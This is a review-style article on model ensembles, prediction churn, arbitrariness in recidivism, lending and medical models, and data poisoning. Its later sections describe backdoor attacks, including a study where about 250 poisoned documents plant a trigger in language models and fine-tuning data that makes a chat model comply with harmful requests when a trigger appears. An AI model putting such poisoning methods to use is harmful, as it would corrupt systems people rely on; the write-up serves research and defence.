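A randomly chosen example is also unlikely to matter much for any particular prediction. *Datamodels* (2022), a study of how predictions depend on individual training examples, illustrates this with a picture of a plane against a blue sky. If the training set has plenty of similar pictures, removing one changes almost nothing. The classification of an unusual image, however, may depend on a few training images, and an attacker can look for those. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training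 images, half of the test images could each be misclassified by mislabelling 35 training images chosen for that test image. Mislabelling an image is a stronger intervention than removing it, because it takes away support for the correct class and also adds support for a wrong one.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) showed that changing a single training image, too slightly to see, can sometimes flip a classifier's prediction. The experiment used 591 test photographs that an image classifier got right. For each photograph, the researchers looked for such a change to one of 1,800 training images that would make the retrained model get it wrong.

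In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied simpler text classifiers and often found a fairly small set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. The training loss of these classifiers is convex, which means it has no separate valleys, so training normally ends at the same solution whatever the seed. Ten classifiers trained with different seeds would therefore be nearly identical, and removing those examples would flip their combined vote too.

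### Retraining on different data

Companies seldom retrain a model on exactly the same data, because new examples have usually arrived. *Wisdom of the Ensemble* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) imitated this with three growing training sets for each of three tasks, where the smallest set contained at least three quarters of the largest. Wang and colleagues trained a single network and an ensemble of twenty on each set, with new starting weights and a new order of examples for every member, and compared the predictions across the three sets.

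The table shows how often two generations gave the same answer to a test input, with score averaging for the ensembles. The last two columns leave out the cases in which both were right, so they show how often both gave the same wrong answer.

| Task | Same answer, single network | Same answer, ensemble of 20 | Same wrong answer, single network | Same wrong answer, ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
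| CIFAR-10 (10 image classes) | 85.4% | 92.8% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 image classes) | 67.2% | 85.7% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Yahoo Answers (10 question topics) | 88.5% | 92.8% | 28.1% | 30.2% |

The ensembles were also more accurate, by 8 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 2 to 3 on the other two tasks, so most of the added consistency came from correct answers. But the share of inputs on which both generations made the same mistake rose on all three tasks, as one would expect if voting and averaging make some occasional errors permanent. Majority voting gave slightly lower consistency than averaging.

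Wang and colleagues also prove that retraining changes an ensemble's average scores by no more than it changes the members' scores on average, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. But a small change in the average scores can still change the predicted class, so the evidence that predictions change less often comes from the experiments.

The results are much less favourable when the training data changes more. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained classifiers for nine chemistry tasks on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample is the same size as the original training set but is drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Two networks trained on different samples had similar accuracy but disagreed on 8% to 22% of the test molecules.

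Prastalo and Jablonka then trained five networks with different seeds on one sample, averaged their scores, and compared this ensemble with one built the same way on another sample. On eight of the nine tasks, the ensembles' rate of disagreement was within one percentage point of the rate for single networks. On the ninth, it was 4.6 points lower. When they instead trained each network on its own bootstrap sample, disagreement fell by 40% to 54% on every task.

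These results fit the averaging formula, in which adding members doesn't reduce the variance they all share. The training sets here had only 304 to 4,658 examples, so the choice of sample apparently mattered far more than the seed. Prastalo and Jablonka point out that Black and colleagues hold the dataset fixed. Even in the test with a missing example, any two training sets were nearly identical. The results on selective ensembles are therefore good evidence about changes of seed and very small changes of data, but little evidence about what happens when much of the data changes.

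### What ten networks cost

Training and running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training and running one. This hardly matters for networks as small as those Black and colleagues used, but it matters a lot for a large model that answers millions of requests.

Several methods reduce the training time. Wang and colleagues tried an older technique called a snapshot ensemble, which saves several versions of a network at different points in the same training run. Twenty snapshots from one extended run took twice the training time of a single network and agreed across generations on 89.9% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.8% for twenty separate networks. Taking the best snapshots from a few separate runs took three times as long as training a single network and reached 93.0%. However, all twenty versions still have to process every input, and those from the same run share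 whatever went wrong in it.

They also ran a single network twenty times on each input with dropout left on. This method was no more consistent than a single network on the two image tasks, and it was less consistent on the question topics.

One additional model may be enough if the aim is only to find the fragile predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka trained two networks on different bootstrap samples and ranked the test molecules by how much the networks disagreed. The top 30% of this ranking contained 48% to 83% of the label changes across ten retrainings.

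Distillation reduces the computation needed for each prediction. The developer trains an ensemble, then trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's scores, and deploys only the student. According to *Reducing Model Jitter* (2022), a study of retraining in language-understanding systems, this is a common way to avoid the slower predictions of an ensemble. But the student has its own random seed, which brings back some of the variation that the ensemble removed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) calls it unclear whether a distilled model keeps the ensemble's reduction in changed predictions.

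Codistillation trains two networks at the same time, without a separate ensemble. Each network learns from the data and from the other's predictions, and the developer keeps one of them. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) tested this on predicting whether people would click on advertisements. Between two retrainings, the predicted probability changed by 0.029 on average for an ordinary network, 0.022 for an ensemble of two and 0.019 for a codistilled network. The ranges of the last two results overlap, so codistillation did about as well as the ensemble with half the computation per prediction. In a separate language-modelling experiment, codistillation reached roughly the same error after 10,000 training steps as ordinary distillation did after 27,000.

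Shamir and Coviello (2020), in *Anti-Distillation*, train the members of an ensemble together while pushing their outputs apart. If one member's score then tends to be high when another's is low, their average varies less than that of independent members. *Anti-Distillation* reports substantially smaller differences between retrainings, but *Reducing Model Jitter* found no significant improvement from the method on its own task.

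A distilled or codistilled network returns only one set of scores, so the developer cannot see whether ten members agreed or split six to four, and cannot run the binomial test, which needs the vote count. Ordinary distillation also trains the student on the ensemble's wrong answers. If all ten members learned the same rule from a poisoned example, the student's training targets reflect that rule too.

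## Decisions about people: medicine, lending and recidivism

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular patient, borrower or prisoner, which is called predictive multiplicity. An organisation usually deploys only one model, so a person's diagnosis or loan can depend on which of several equally good models it happened to pick. Combining models reduces that dependence considerably. Whether people get better decisions depends on the errors the models share and on what happens to the cases they disagree on.

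### How often two models agree about one person

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured disagreement about individuals with a quantity they call self-consistency. It is the probability that two models from the same training procedure give a person the same prediction. If B models vote on someone, with B₀ votes for one class and B₁ for the other, the estimate is

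self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

If B₀ of the B models predict 0 for a person and B₁ predict 1, then B₀·B₁ of the B(B − 1)/2 pairs of models disagree. Self-consistency is the fraction of pairs that agree. With 101 models, the number Cooper and colleagues normally used, a unanimous vote gives a self-consistency of 1, a vote of 81 to 20 gives 0.68, and a vote of 51 to 50 gives 0.495. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a person whom all 101 models misclassify also scores 1.

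Each of these models learns from its own bootstrap sample, as in Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry experiments, and Cooper and colleagues held other sources of chance fixed as far as they could. Self-consistency therefore shows how much a prediction depends on which records happened to be in the training set.

For some people, the prediction depends almost entirely on which model happens to make it. One of the datasets, COMPAS, contains records of US defendants and is a standard test case for predicting who will reoffend. With random forests, which are themselves ensembles of decision trees, about half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that fewer than about 82% of the models agreed on them. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so their prediction was practically a coin toss. Average error rates were fairly similar across racial groups,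 so someone who checked only those rates would have missed the problem.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less disagreement using data from RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scoring systems of similar accuracy, each of which adds up whole-number points for facts about a prisoner, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of these people, and two systems drawn at random agreed 91% of the time. On the people for whom the 78 were not unanimous, two systems therefore agreed only about 70% of the time.

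The scoring systems gave quite different points for the same fact, so they were not near-copies of each other. Singh and Castillo required that a worse record never lower the risk score and that error rates be similar across groups, and they suggest that these requirements may have narrowed the choice of models. They also trained every system on the same records. The COMPAS forests had neither restriction and were trained on resampled data, so the two studies don't give a general rate of disagreement between equally good models.

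In medical imaging, how often networks disagree when only their random seed differs can vary widely with the images and the network design. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports results for five sets of images and four network designs, with 50 networks trained for each combination. The networks in a combination differed only in the starting weights of their last layer. At least one network dissented on 1.2% of blood cell test images with one design, and on 50% of breast ultrasound test images with another.

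Choosing the network with the best test result doesn't solve this. On breast ultrasound, networks of the same design differed in accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, but the test set had only 156 images. Of the 1,000 networks, the researchers could show only two to be worse than the best in their group. Their statistical test was cautious and can miss small differences, but a hospital with a similar amount of data would have just as little reason to prefer one network to another.

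### Differences between groups

Random variation in training can also make a model look discriminatory. Fairness studies often compare a model's error rates for different groups, such as its false positive rate, which in recidivism prediction is the share of people who did not reoffend that the model predicted would reoffend. Many of these studies train only a few models. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models trained on the same task had very different error rates for the same group, so a large gap between groups in one model may be mostly due to chance in the selection of its training sample.

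When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, most of the gaps between groups were small. For simple statistical models trained on the COMPAS recidivism dataset, the average false positive rate was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Many earlier studies reported much larger gaps. Cooper and colleagues conclude that variance explains most of the unfairness observed on the standard datasets, though they don't calculate its share of each gap.

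They then combined the models by majority vote and let the ensemble abstain when self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for the ensemble to make a prediction. The binomial test in selective ensembles would accept 61 votes out of 101, because it only tests whether the vote differs significantly from an even split. When the vote on a person is 61 to 40, two randomly chosen models would agree only 52% of the time.

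In a second, two-stage version, each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote among models trained on resampled data, which makes the voters steadier and abstentions less frequent. The table shows error rates in percent for three of the datasets. The ensemble columns include only the people for whom the ensemble made a prediction.

| Dataset and error | Groups compared | Single models, average | One-stage ensemble | Two-stage ensemble |
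|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), false negatives | men / women | 11.6 / 5.3 | 7.6 / 3.5 | 10.7 / 4.9 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives | Hispanic or Latino / others | 10.1 / 9.4 | 3.3 / 2.2 | 8.0 / 5.8 |
| COMPAS, false positives | non-white / white | 14.7 / 12.6 | 11.4 / 8.4 | 12.9 / 11.1 |

Error rates fell for every group, but the gaps between groups did not always shrink. On the mortgage data, the gap between Hispanic or Latino applicants and other applicants grew from 0.7 points to 1.1 with one stage and 2.2 with two, because the ensembles helped the other applicants more. On COMPAS, the gap went from 2.1 points to 3.0 with one stage and 1.8 with two, but these figures vary by one or two points between repetitions, so the changes may be due to chance. On the income data, predictions were initially less consistent for men than for women, and a clear gap remained. Cooper and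 colleagues count this dataset as one of two exceptions to their finding.

So the evidence that averaging reveals small gaps is stronger than the evidence that voting closes them. The COMPAS gap was already down to 2.1 points before anyone combined the models' predictions. Averaging instead removed the chance of drawing a single model with a much larger gap.

Part of the fall in error comes from leaving out difficult cases. On the income data, single models misclassified 17% of people, while the one-stage ensemble was wrong on 8% of the predictions it made. The error rate was close to 40% among the people on whom it abstained. Abstaining therefore prevented many wrong predictions, but it also withheld correct predictions from many people.

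### Agreement on wrong answers

The ensembles in the medical study made a prediction only if all members agreed, which is a stricter rule than binomial testing or a self-consistency threshold. For two of the four designs, the table shows how often two single networks agreed and how often the predictions of two ensembles of ten matched.

| Images | ResNet50, single | ResNet50, ten members | ConvNeXt, single | ConvNeXt, ten members |
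|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Retina scans | 94.6% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 96.7% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Breast ultrasound | 90.0% | 87.9% | 92.9% | 93.7% |

The gains look modest, but *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* calls the ensemble figures conservative, because the second ensemble may abstain where the first made a prediction. Such abstentions must account for nearly all of the shortfall from 100%, because two ensembles of ten would give opposite unanimous answers only about twice in a million attempts, even on an image that splits the networks evenly between two classes. With so many divided cases in breast ultrasound with ResNet50, one ensemble was often unanimous on an image where the other was not. The fall there therefore doesn't mean that ensembles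 contradicted each other more often than single networks did.

On the chest X-rays, the ensembles agreed with each other more than single networks did, but on some images every network and every ensemble gave the same wrong answer. The study gives no count of these images. It attributes the errors to biases that the networks share, and warns that abstention can't detect them because the members never disagree.

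All the networks started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same 223,414 X-rays. Some of the labels marked a condition as uncertain, and the researchers changed these to "present" for three of the conditions they tested and "absent" for the other two. The study doesn't trace any errors to this rule. But if the rule led one network to report fluid around the lungs where there was none, it could easily have led the other 49 to do the same, and changing the seed would not have prevented it.

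Changing the network design can change which errors are visible. When the researchers replaced a small design with a larger one, accuracy on the X-rays stayed at roughly 83%, but 5.2% of the cases switched between unanimous and divided. Some predictions that looked certain across 50 seeds were therefore certain only for one design. On retina scans and breast ultrasound, the larger design was more than four percentage points more accurate and produced fewer divided cases.

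The high agreement in the Catalan study likewise includes many shared errors. The models from which Singh and Castillo started their search were wrong about 35.4% of the people released in 2019. Suppose the 78 scoring systems were about as accurate. There are only two possible outcomes, so when two systems disagree, exactly one is wrong. Disagreement on 9% of people then accounts for only 4.5 points of each system's error rate, and both systems are wrong about roughly 31% of people. Singh and Castillo also attribute the high agreement to the overlap in the models' errors.

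### Cases near the border

Ensembles that average scores can still disagree with each other, mainly about cases where the average is close to the border between two classes. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to sampling error. A small ensemble is a random sample of the models that training could produce, so its average score differs somewhat from the average over all of them. If that overall average is near 0.5, a small difference can change the prediction.

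Suppose a loan applicant's repayment score averages 0.53 across all possible models, and a single model's score typically lies 0.2 from that average. The average score of an ensemble of ten models then typically lies about 0.06 from it. If the ensemble averages follow a bell curve, about 32% of them fall below 0.5, and two separate ensembles give different answers 43% of the time. With a hundred models each, they still differ about 12% of the time. For an applicant whose average across all models is 0.70, two ensembles of ten almost never differ.

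The Catalan models' predictions also differed mostly for people whose scores were near the threshold. Banerjee and colleagues' system refers a case to a human when the case's rating falls below a chosen level. The rating is the distance between the ensemble's average score and 0.5, minus the average change that small disturbances cause in the members' scores. For example, an average score of 0.80 and an average change of 0.10 give a rating of 0.20.

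The most detailed results are for judging whether two sentences mean the same. A single model failed to refer about 40% of its wrong predictions to the reviewer, compared with about 25% for ensembles of three and 15% for all 100 models together, so more than half of the improvement came from adding two models. Larger ensembles also referred more correct predictions. For the errors that even 100 models fail to refer, the average prediction clearly favors the wrong answer and continues to do so as models are added, so training more would not help much.

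### Who takes the undecided cases

A stable prediction may still be unjustified. COMPAS records new arrests, not new crimes, and police arrest some groups more often than others. Models trained on these records may consistently predict a high risk for someone because similar people are arrested more often. Retraining the models or taking a vote among them would then give the same result. Singh and Castillo avoided this particular problem by counting only people who returned to prison under sentence for a new crime, whom they identified using a detailed set of legal rules.

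Removing disagreement between models can make an unjustified prediction harder to escape. If every lender's model rejects the same applicant, applying elsewhere won't help. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* notes that variation between models sometimes prevents this kind of systematic exclusion. But it argues that medicine is different, because patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment and can't meaningfully consent to a decision that depends on a random seed.

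Cooper and colleagues accept that predictions can be perfectly consistent and wrong. They see some advantage in a measure that ignores recorded labels, since those labels may reflect discrimination. They claim that arbitrariness is a separate fault, which the usual comparisons of error rates hide. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), connects it with the law's concern about arbitrary decisions and due process. This is a reasonable defence of measuring consistency, but it doesn't explain how to find errors that the models share. The medical study recommends separate checks for bias and work on the data itself, neither of which voting can replace.

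There is also a practical difficulty, because every abstention leaves a case for someone else to decide, and there can be many. With a threshold of 0.75, the one-stage ensemble would abstain on almost half the people in the COMPAS test data. For sentence pairs, Banerjee and colleagues' rule for setting the threshold allows nearly a third of cases to go to a human. They also assume that the human is always right, which is optimistic for cases hard enough to make the models disagree.

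Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending, so referring undecided cases to an expert may keep more people in prison. If one group's predictions are less consistent, as men's were in the income data, more of its members also wait for a slower decision. Cooper and colleagues reply that uneven abstention is arguably better than giving one group more arbitrary and inaccurate predictions, and that they rarely saw large differences. They also say that some applications can't tolerate many abstentions, and that the threshold should depend on the context. The medical researchers argue that referring cases to doctors when the models disagree fits clinical responsibility, but they did not measure how this affected doctors' decisions or patients' health.

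Singh and Castillo propose a rule that always makes a prediction. Each person receives the lowest risk score that any of the 78 systems gives, so if even one system predicts "will not reoffend", that becomes the final prediction. They justify this by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A prisoner often can't see the scoring system, let alone find a more lenient one on which to base an appeal, and the rule has the same effect as granting that appeal automatically. Each assessment can also be traced to one readable list of points, which isn't possible with a majority vote.

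On the people released in 2019, the rule was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the models at the start of the search. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend fell from 43.0% to 27.8%. But the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%, which Singh and Castillo acknowledge is worse for public safety. The tool in use missed 84.3% of reoffenders. When Singh and Castillo gave both kinds of error equal weight, the lowest-risk rule also did better than combining the models in the ordinary way.

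This is partly because the models shared a bias towards high risk, which a majority vote preserves and taking the lowest score counteracts. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed since the others were released. As a result, about 55% of people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data. The training method gave both outcomes equal weight, which should have offset some of this imbalance, but Singh and Castillo still name the missing people as one reason for the rule's success.

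The lowest-risk rule works only if the direction of the shared error is known, and it becomes more lenient with every model added. It also means that one low score is enough to rate a person low-risk. That is harmless if all 78 models were built in good faith for the same task, but anyone who could tamper with one of them could get a chosen prisoner rated low-risk, however the other 77 scored him.

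## Poison that every model learns: a random forest and a set of language models

All 78 scoring systems learn from the same records, so tampering with those records can affect every system at once. How well a vote among them limits the damage depends on the kind of tampering. Many unrelated errors in the records tend to cause different mistakes in different systems, while records that all teach one false rule can cause the same mistake in all of them.

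### Wrong labels and a white square

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tried both kinds of tampering on a random forest of 100 decision trees. They used 8,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, which both contain small greyscale pictures in ten classes. For comparison, they also trained logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), two single models that classify a picture by weighted sums of its pixels.

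In the label-flipping attack, they picked training pictures at random and gave each a random wrong label. In the backdoor attack, they put a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some training pictures and relabelled these as class 0, which is the digit zero in one collection and T-shirts in the other. They then put the same square on test pictures from the other nine classes. The attack success rate is the share of these marked test pictures that a model assigned to class 0. All figures in the table are percentages.

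| Pictures and model | Accuracy, clean training data | Accuracy, 20% of labels flipped | Accuracy, backdoor in 5% of pictures | Attack success rate, backdoor in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 90.10 | 98.56 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00 | 79.05 | 83.30 | 99.61 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.80 | 100.00 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.30 | 96.67 |
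| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.65 | 76.15 | 99.28 |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.55 | 99.22 |

With a fifth of its training labels wrong, the forest misclassified only 15 more digits and four more pictures of clothing out of 2,000. (On clothing, it lost more accuracy with 5% of the labels flipped than with 20%, so differences this small are mostly chance.) The linear models lost between five and seven percentage points. The backdoor barely affected any model's accuracy on unmarked pictures, but the forest assigned every marked digit and all but about 14 of 1,800 marked pictures of clothing to class 0.

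### Why the same forest resists one attack and not the other

Khan and Abusaqer built the forest with the software library scikit-learn. They mention no setting other than the number of trees, so the library's defaults presumably apply. By default, scikit-learn trains each tree on its own bootstrap sample and considers only 28 randomly drawn pixels, out of 784, at each split. It averages the trees' scores, but a fully grown tree normally gives one class a score of one and the others zero, so averaging amounts to counting votes.

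Of the roughly 800 sevens in the training set, for example, random flipping at 20% mislabels about 160, or about 18 as each of the other nine digits. A fully grown tree reproduces the labels of its training examples, including the wrong ones, so it makes mistakes on test pictures that resemble a mislabelled seven. Another tree has a different sample and different pixels to choose from, so its mistakes fall on other pictures and often on other digits. If each of the 100 trees independently followed a random training label, a test picture of a seven would get about 80 votes for seven and about two for each of the other digits. Real trees are not independent, but the correct class starts with a very large lead. In the terms used earlier, random flips mostly add variance and leave the mode prediction right.

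The white square works in the opposite way. A branch that has collected mostly sevens also contains some marked sevens labeled zero. A corner pixel separates these from the rest almost perfectly, because a digit seldom reaches the corner. Any of the square's nine pixels can make this separation. At each branching there is about a 28% chance that at least one of them is among the 28 pixels drawn, and over ten branchings the chance is about 96%. The trees may use different pixels of the square at different depths, but they learn the same rule. This is an inferred explanation of Khan and Abusaqer's result, since they did not examine individual trees.

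The bootstrap samples don't prevent this. Each leaves out about 37% of the pictures, so a tree receives about 250 of the 400 marked ones, and practically no tree receives fewer than 220. Even if only one picture were marked, it would be in the samples of about 63 trees out of 100. So little poison may not teach a tree anything, but with samples of this size, most of the trees would still be trained on it.

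Combining different kinds of models wouldn't have helped. A vote among the three models in the table can defeat the backdoor only on pictures where at least two of them resist it. The forest never resisted it on digits, so the vote could succeed only where both linear models did, which was on at most 0.4% of the marked pictures. On clothing, it could succeed on at most 1.5%. The three models use different methods, and their accuracy on clean digits varies by more than ten percentage points, yet they all learned the same rule from the pictures they shared.

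### How far the forest result goes

This small study uses one fixed random seed, a plainly visible trigger and two simple attacks. It also doesn't compare one tree with the whole forest, which would isolate the effect of voting. The linear models differ from the forest in much more than the number of votes. Khan and Abusaqer say their result doesn't show that random forests are robust to poisoning in general.

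*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) found that flipping labels lowered the accuracy of ordinary random forests by 9.2 points on average, and that the loss grew in proportion to the share of labels flipped. Other kinds of damage, such as adding noise or setting values to zero, lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. Combining several forests, each trained on a smaller training set, gave better protection against flipping. This is a different defence from voting among models trained on the same data.

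The number of classes may account for some of the gap between the two studies. Khan and Abusaqer's data had ten classes, so the wrong labels were split among nine wrong answers. With only two classes, every wrong label supports the same wrong answer, so the correct class leads by 80 to 20 instead of 80 to about two.

An attacker can also give many similar examples the same wrong label. Someone who relabels 500 of the 800 sevens as ones changes about 6% of all labels, less than a third of what the random attack changed. But most sevens in the training data, and in nearly every bootstrap sample, are then labeled as ones, so most trees would probably vote "one" on a typical seven. Sevens make up about a tenth of the test set, so accuracy would fall by up to ten percentage points, which the owner would notice if the test labels are clean. The attack would be harder to notice if it relabeled only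 sevens with a particular crossbar.

Every neural network in a seed-based ensemble trains on all the wrong labels, while each tree in a forest misses about a third of them. Ten retrained networks may therefore do somewhat less well under random flipping than the forest did.

### One network or several

The most useful experiment would train a single network and an ensemble of networks on the same backdoored data and compare their attack success rates. Such comparisons are rare. *DOBEL*, which proposes a way to detect backdoors in ensembles, notes that researchers have paid little attention to the subject. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists majority votes among the defences against poisoning, but in the ones it describes, each classifier is trained on only part of the data.

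One can still predict the vote's result from the share of training runs that learn the backdoor. Voting defeats a backdoor that only a minority of runs learn, but makes it work more often if most runs learn it. For example, if 90% of runs give marked inputs the attacker's class and the rest give the correct class, a majority vote of 11 runs gives the attacker's class about 99.97% of the time. The same calculation shows why voting removes almost all ordinary errors when 90% of runs are right.

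*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) suggests when training runs disagree. It planted a backdoor in models that match images with captions, then measured how much more similar the models rated two images when both carried the trigger. Models with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, models with five million learned it sometimes, and models with 30 million learned it every time, with scores always between 5.1 and 5.9 standard deviations. An ensemble could therefore raise or lower the backdoor's success rate at five million parameters, but could hardly change it at 30 million. In the same experiments, the attack's success stayed almost constant when the clean training data shrank and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

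A Bayesian neural network is related to an ensemble. Training gives it a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one value, and its prediction can average many networks drawn from those ranges. *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution* (2022) makes the contrary claim that these networks naturally resist data poisoning, and reports that poisoning attacks perform very badly against them. But it proposes a rival attack that puts the backdoor directly into the model, so a weak result for poisoning makes its own attack look better. The paper also assumes that the user removes noise from the data before training, which would protect a single ordinary network too. And a Bayesian network is trained differently from ten separate networks, so the claim is weak evidence about seeds.

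### Seventy-two language models

The largest set of repeated runs on poisoned data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models got more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model size and amount of data.

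Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. A poisoned document begins with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents are meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Each of the 24 resulting settings was run three times with different random seeds, which gave 72 models. The three models from each setting are in effect a small ensemble trained on poisoned data.

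To measure the attack's success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger means the text is clearly degraded.

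Whether the poisoning worked did not depend on the random seed. Souly and colleagues report that all models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, with increases of more than 200, and that 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The study gives the average and range over three runs, not the result of each run. The size of the effect varied. According to Anthropic's account, the increase at the end of training with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and mostly between 400 and 520 for the others. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

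If all 48 models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, it is unlikely to fail in much more than 6% of training runs, at least if the settings are similar enough to pool. Even at a 6% failure rate, two or more members of an ensemble of three would have the backdoor 99% of the time. Combining models of different sizes would not help either, since a 13-billion-parameter model that had processed more than 20 times as much clean text learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents.

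Voting is less straightforward with language models than with classifiers, because each model writes different gibberish and no two outputs match. A system that abstains when its members disagree would detect a problem, but the user would still get no answer, which is the purpose of the attack. Averaging the members' probabilities for each next token would still produce gibberish, because the average of several nearly random choices is also nearly random.

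Agreement between models is easier to see with another backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, which makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They took Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, at three stages of its original training and continued training it on poisoned text. With three seeds per stage and the same small step size for weight updates, the backdoor worked well after four batches of poisoned text, however much clean text the model had already processed. With the original, larger step size, the runs from the earliest stage were noisier. Ensemble members with this backdoor would all switch to German after the trigger, so a vote on the language of the answer would choose German, as the attacker intended.

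### Near the threshold

With between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, some training runs may well learn the gibberish backdoor while others don't. Perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but only after about 150 to 250 in the smallest model. Souly and colleagues tested no totals between 100 and 250. If 40% of runs learned the backdoor at some number in that range, a large ensemble would resist the attack, though a single model often would not.

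The gain would be small, because an attacker who can place 150 documents on the web can probably place 250. The threshold is also hard to know in advance, and just above it, voting helps the attacker. Reducing the number of poisoned documents helps a defender more than adding models to the ensemble.

Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Companies also train language models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In follow-up tests, Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive this stage, though they consider the evidence from other studies inconclusive. So the 250-document result shows that repeated runs learn a simple rule very reliably, but not that a finished chatbot would keep it.

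An attacker can also poison the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Each result is the median of five runs. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern extends to larger models and to more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

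### Models from different companies

A cautious user might combine models from several companies instead of retraining one. These models' errors are less alike than those from repeated runs of one model, but much more alike than they would be if the errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%, respectively.

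After allowing for other features of the models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard but only 2.2 on the second. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even across companies and designs. This is a problem for ensembles, which need models that are accurate but make different errors. Part of the effect may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer are counted as making the same error, and such questions form a larger share of the few that good models are marked wrong on.

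The effective number of independent members is low across quite different tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) asked nine language models to judge how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and any number of similar models equivalent to at most 2.6. The first five provided 90% of what all nine did. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found an effective number of 2.9 for 17 models that answer questions about images. Correlations there averaged 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families.

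*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares repeating one model with combining several on rough estimates of quantities. On any given question, repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's usual answer, just as models with different seeds do on a fixed input, but the usual answer was often off. Over all questions, the errors of one model's answers had a correlation of about 0.9 in most of the tests, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 worth 1.65. Changing the model therefore helped only slightly more than asking the same one again. Unlike *Hidden Clones*, this paper did not find models of the same family noticeably more alike than others.

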